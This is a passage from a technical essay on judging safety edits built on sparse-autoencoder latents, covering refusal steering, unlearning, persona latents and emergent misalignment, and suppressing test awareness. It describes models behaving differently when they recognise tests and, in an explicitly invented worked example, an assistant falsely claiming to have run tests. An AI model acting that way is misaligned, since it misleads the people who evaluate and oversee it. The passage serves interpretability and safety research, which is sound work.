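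The ambiguity then lies in the choice of examples and extraction method. If all the examples of deception are also formal, the vector will include formality however many examples there are. Different extraction methods can give very different vectors, as with the two sentiment directions in Llama. Labelled examples also can't reveal a concept nobody thought to label, and finding such concepts is a major reason to train a dictionary.

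An engineer who can write good examples should therefore test the average difference first and use a latent only if it changes the behaviour more or has fewer side effects. For a concept discovered through a dictionary, it makes sense to start with a latent that appears across several seeds, try a group if the concept is split among latents, and consider a subspace if the seeds share one but divide it into different latents. Retraining with a steadier method takes more compute, and checking that it worked still requires several seeds.

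## Judging a safety edit built on sparse latents

An edit to a latent, a group of latents or a subspace may serve as evidence that a model is safe to use. How much the choice of dictionary matters depends on what that evidence has to prove.

### What different safety claims require

The claim "Ablating this latent made the model deceive users less often" is about behaviour, so one dictionary is enough to test it. The engineer has to compare the edited model with the unedited one on tasks that weren't used to choose the latent. To attribute the change to this latent, the engineer also has to show that other edits of the same size reduce deception less.

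"This latent is the model's representation of deception" is a claim about the language model, so it should hold regardless of which SAE the engineer trained. SAEs trained with other seeds and dictionary sizes should contain a counterpart to the latent, and that counterpart should pass the output test. Even then, the label could be wrong, because every dictionary might merge deception with something that usually accompanies it.

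"No dangerous latent was active" and "the dangerous knowledge is gone" are claims of absence, so they require a complete dictionary, in which every dangerous concept has a latent that is active whenever the concept is present. No existing SAE is close to complete, because larger dictionaries contain latents that smaller ones lack and many latents miss some of the text their labels cover. Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds doesn't show completeness, since all of them could miss the same rare concept. An alarm from a latent-based monitor is therefore more informative than the absence of one.

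### Refusal steering and its cost

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, refuse more unsafe requests. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents on one layer and recorded which latents were active while the model refused a single dangerous request. This gave 52 candidates. They clamped each one's activation to 12 on 250 test prompts and chose latent 22373, which raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

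The table shows results for that latent, the runner-up, and a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Edit | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| System prompt | 70% | 18% | 68% | 84% |
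| Latent 20528 at 12 | 79% | 19% | 58% | 77% |
| Latent 22373 at 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Latent 22373 at 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Both latents at 12 | 99% | 90% | 26% | 8% |

Much of the edit's effect is a general increase in refusals, on safe prompts as well as unsafe ones. Without an edit, the model refuses unsafe prompts 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. With latent 22373 at 12, the gap shrinks to 28 points, so the model has become worse at telling the two apart. Latent 20528 came second in the search but gives a gap of 60 points. The search might have picked it if it had also scored candidates on safe prompts.

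O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the model's answers to the general tests, so refusals did not cause the lower scores. With latent 22373 clamped, the model chose answer C on MMLU far more often than any other. Clamping an unrelated latent for Western philosophy could lower the scores even more, which suggests that the strong clamp caused the drop, rather than anything specific to refusal. Weaker clamps lowered the scores much less. With both refusal latents clamped at 4, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 54% to 13%, while the MMLU score fell by only three points.

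The search also provides a control. Only nine of the 52 latents raised refusals of unsafe prompts by more than one percentage point, so a strong clamp on an arbitrary latent doesn't usually have this effect. However, all 52 were latents active during a refusal, not random directions. A similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B also raised refusals and lowered test scores.

These results support the claim about behaviour, as long as the claim includes the side effects. They don't support calling latent 22373 the model's representation of refusal, because even this one dictionary contains two latents that produce refusals, with different side effects. The steering results come from one SAE per language model, and O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of dictionary size to future work.

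### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a model without harming the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt at this with SAEs in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To rule out most lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

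One latent in Google's Gemma 2B was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. On a question that activated it, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99 after the latent was ablated. Clamping the latent to about −20 gave one of the wrong answers a probability above 0.99. A model that had lost the knowledge would more plausibly have spread its probability over the four options. Since the latent's value never normally goes below zero, the clamp removed its contribution and also added a large vector pointing the opposite way.

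Farrell and colleagues tested whether the vector's direction matters by keeping the original latents as triggers but replacing their decoder directions with those of randomly chosen latents. Unlearning became much less effective in Gemma-2-2B but worked just as well in the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the SAE may therefore have done little more than detect biology text, after which any large disturbance would have worked. When the edit used several latents, its side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, a method that fine-tunes the model's weights.

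In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) got much better results by editing only some prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. Find latents whose squared activation is much higher on text about the dangerous topic than on ordinary text.
2. For each prompt, compute the share of tokens on which at least one of these latents is active.
3. Flag the prompt if this share exceeds the 95th percentile for ordinary text.
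4. On flagged prompts, clamp all the chosen latents to a large negative value at every token. Leave other prompts alone.

On Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on the selected WMDP-Bio questions fell from 100% to 29.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model kept 99.3% of its accuracy on selected general questions. Accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions was 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with the method of Farrell and colleagues.

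Much of the improvement probably comes from deciding when to edit. The threshold flags about 5% of the ordinary text used to set it, so the method leaves the model unchanged on most harmless prompts. This could also make the result less dependent on the dictionary, since two SAEs with quite different latents for biology might flag nearly the same prompts. But it weakens the case that the chosen latents carry the knowledge. Repeating the random-direction test with this method would show whether the decoder directions of those latents matter. The main results of Muhamed and colleagues use a single public SAE with about 16,000 latents.

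Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) compared dictionaries of about 4,000 to 64,000 latents in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They fine-tuned four models on profiles of invented authors, then suppressed the latents most specific to one author. They measured selectivity, the increase in the model's prediction loss on questions about that author divided by the increase on questions about the others. A value of 1 means the edit raises both losses equally. As dictionaries grew, selectivity rose from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.3 to 2.0.

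An engineer who tried only the smallest dictionary on GPT-2 Large would have concluded that the edit doesn't work. Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help when they separate the target author's latents from everyone else's. Reconstruction error could also explain the difference. The edited model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, while the baseline is the original model, so the increases in loss on the target and elsewhere both include any damage from reconstruction. If an edit raises the loss by 5 on the target and 1 elsewhere, selectivity, the ratio of the two, is 5. Adding 10 to both for poor reconstruction gives 15/11, or about 1.4. A larger dictionary that only improved reconstruction would therefore look more selective. Measuring both increases from the unedited reconstruction would separate the two explanations.

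In all of these experiments, the weights still contain the knowledge, and the edit works only while the SAE is running inside the model. Hatua and colleagues warn against presenting such an edit as "certified deletion". In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) count reversibility as an advantage of steering over fine-tuning. It helps an operator who may want to switch an edit off, but it undermines a claim that the knowledge has been deleted.

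### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ranked latents by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, steered the model with 1,000 candidates, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

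The "toxic persona" latent was the most effective. Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The edit used for each latent was the strongest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The case for the edit is stronger because it can both suppress malicious answers in a misaligned model and produce them in a well-behaved one. Disrupting the model could be enough to suppress malicious answers, but it is unlikely to make a well-behaved model malicious while leaving it coherent. Searching through 1,000 candidates makes a lucky find more likely, though Wang and colleagues report that the chosen latents worked in several misaligned models. They also repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds, but this varied the language model and not the SAE, so it doesn't show whether a second SAE would contain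 the same latent. This is strong evidence that the direction affects misalignment in GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the latent is the only possible description of the cause, especially since nine others have similar effects.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened latents related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misaligned answers. This is good evidence that persona-like directions contribute to emergent misalignment in more than one model, but latents with similar descriptions aren't necessarily interchangeable.

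### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. Developers can look for an internal representation of being tested, suppress it and run the test again. Two commentaries on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describe similar work. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains that Anthropic looked for awareness of testing that the model did not put into words, then studied the effects of suppressing the representations. A summary titled *White-Box Interpretability* reports unspoken awareness in about 6.5% of the turns in Anthropic's audits.

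According to the same summary, Anthropic measured this awareness with contrastive vectors, which don't come from an SAE. It used SAE latents for other purposes, such as tracing concealment in two episodes of wrongdoing by early versions of the model. The awareness vectors therefore depend on the choice of contrasting examples, but not on the seed of an SAE.

The evidence needed to interpret a suppression test depends on its outcome. Suppose the rate of bad behaviour rises from 1% to 5% when a developer suppresses awareness. If random vectors of the same length raise it to 4%, most of the increase comes from disturbing the model. If they leave it at 1%, the developer has good evidence that the direction matters and that the original test understated the rate of bad behaviour. One vector and a set of random controls are enough to support this conclusion.

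Suppose instead that behaviour doesn't change. The developer can conclude that the model behaves well whether or not it knows about the test only if the edit removed all of its awareness. The model might also represent the test in a way that the vector misses. Repeating the edit with vectors from other examples, or with latents from several dictionaries, makes this less likely but can't rule it out, so it is harder to show that good behaviour doesn't depend on awareness of the test than to show that it does.

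Developers also have other evidence to weigh. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even if an edit changes behaviour as intended, a simpler method might do better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering and detection methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer taken from the public labels of SAE latents. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, instruction-following and fluency. The detection score is the probability that a method rates a passage with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing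 gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.62 |
| Average difference | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the labels, which often describe single words rather than broader ideas. But in the last row, choosing latents with labelled examples made SAEs almost as good as the best methods at detection without improving steering at all, which limits this explanation. A latent that reliably detects deception may therefore be a poor one to edit.

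Later work makes SAEs look more competitive. *Steering LLMs?* matched latents to the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each site, it kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs that also passed a check on the latent's effect on the output. On several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. A random sample of 100 latents with their public labels did about as badly as SAE latents did in AxBench, so the choice of latents and labels seems to matter a lot.

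But this procedure also chooses the concepts, because it drops any tag without a good latent. A safety engineer usually starts with a concept and has to find a latent for it. Liu and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance, so their results are more relevant here. Their SAE methods beat the average difference on most tasks, but not all.

AxBench isn't a complete guide to safety edits either. It tests whether a method can insert a topic into an answer, which suits prompting because developers train models to follow instructions. But an engineer may need to suppress a behaviour that the model continues despite instructions. For example, the system prompt barely lowered Phi-3 Mini's scores on the general tests, but it raised refusals of unsafe prompts by only 11 percentage points, while the stronger latent edits raised them by more than 30.

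### Discovering concepts or acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results for SAEs. When the concept is already known, as in steering, unlearning or detection, there are many other ways to act on it. They cite a test on 113 classification tasks in which SAE codes gave no advantage over classifiers that used the model's own activations, and suggest this is because a reconstruction contains less information than the original. They expect SAEs to help with listing concepts that nobody thought to look for, where prompts and classifiers are much less useful. Examples include finding what a model represents while it does arithmetic, or which properties of a headline predict its readership.

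The persona experiments fit this account well. OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" latent by checking which latents had changed, not by starting with the concept and searching for a latent to match. Once they understood the problem, they could restore the model's behaviour without the SAE by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

Discovery also depends less on a unique dictionary. If a latent that appears under only one seed leads an engineer to a real problem, the engineer can write examples of the problem and confirm it by other means. Again, an audit that finds nothing doesn't rule out a problem, because the dictionary may lack the relevant latent. This makes it worthwhile to audit with several seeds, and disagreement between them is useful here because each dictionary may contain latents that the others lack.

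The distinction is a guide to where SAEs are likely to be worth the effort, but it doesn't rule out editing with them. The later version, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, makes the weaker claim that SAEs "may be less effective" for acting on known concepts. Comparing an SAE edit directly with a prompt and an average difference is more reliable than applying a general rule.

### A worked assessment

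Suppose a coding assistant sometimes reports that it has run tests when it hasn't. An engineer finds a latent labelled "claiming unfinished work is done" in an SAE with 65,536 latents, and ablates it on every token the assistant writes. The example and its numbers are invented. Another engineer might reasonably choose different thresholds, except for Li's bound of 0.25 on the relative squared error ε.

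Before testing, the engineer records the full specification of the edit and the version of the language model. She also records that she chose this latent from 40 candidates, using tasks she won't reuse. Then she writes down the thresholds.

| Test | Threshold | If the edit passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports on 1,000 new tasks | Rate falls by at least half | The edit reduces false reports on such tasks | Make no safety claim |
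| Twenty random vectors of the same length | The edit does better than all of them | The direction matters | Any disturbance of this size might work |
| General ability and refusals of safe requests | No more than one point worse | The cost is acceptable | Report a trade-off |
| A prompt and an average difference | The edit does better than both | There is a practical reason to use the SAE | Prefer the simpler method |
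| Output test with five new seeds | ε at most 0.25 in each | The effect is not peculiar to one SAE | Name the SAE in every claim |
| Output test at a quarter and four times the size | ε at most 0.25 in each | The effect does not depend on this size | Look for splitting or merged concepts |
| Other kinds of deception | Rate falls by at least half | A broader label may be right | Keep the label narrow |
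| False reports that remain | None on tasks where the latent was inactive before the edit | No sign of another cause | Something else also produces false reports |

False reports fall from 12% to 3%, a drop of 9 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points. The random vectors leave the rate between 10% and 13%. A latent no better than a random vector would beat all twenty only one time in 21. The separate tasks matter because, if the engineer had compared all 40 candidates with the same twenty vectors and reported the best, that latent would have beaten every vector two times in three even if all 40 were useless.

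The edit lowers general ability by 0.3 points and doesn't change refusals. An instruction to report accurately reduces false reports to 6%, and the average difference reduces them to 5%. The edit therefore passes the first four tests, and the engineer can recommend it for this assistant.

The output test gives ε values of 0.12, 0.17, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.71. Four of the five pass, which is still compatible with a true pass rate as low as 34%. The smaller dictionary passes. In the larger one, the closest latent covers only false reports about tests. Ablating it alone gives an ε of 0.48, and ablating it with two related latents gives 0.19. The concept seems to have split, so a team with the larger dictionary should edit all three.

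On a different task, where the assistant invents sources, the rate of false statements stays at 8% after the edit. The dictionary trained from one seed also has no good counterpart to the latent. So the engineer shouldn't call it the model's representation of deception, but she can defend calling it "a latent that contributes to false reports of finished work."

Thirty false reports remain in the 1,000 tasks, and in 22 of them the latent was inactive even before the edit. Something else in the model can therefore produce false reports, and a monitor based only on this latent would miss those 22. The engineer can claim that ablating this latent, in this SAE, reduced false reports from 12% to 3% on these tasks, and that the effect carried over to four of five retrained SAEs, but she can't claim that the model no longer makes false reports. Even if none had remained, the 95% upper bound on the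 rate would have been about 0.3%, and that bound would apply only to tasks like the ones she tested.
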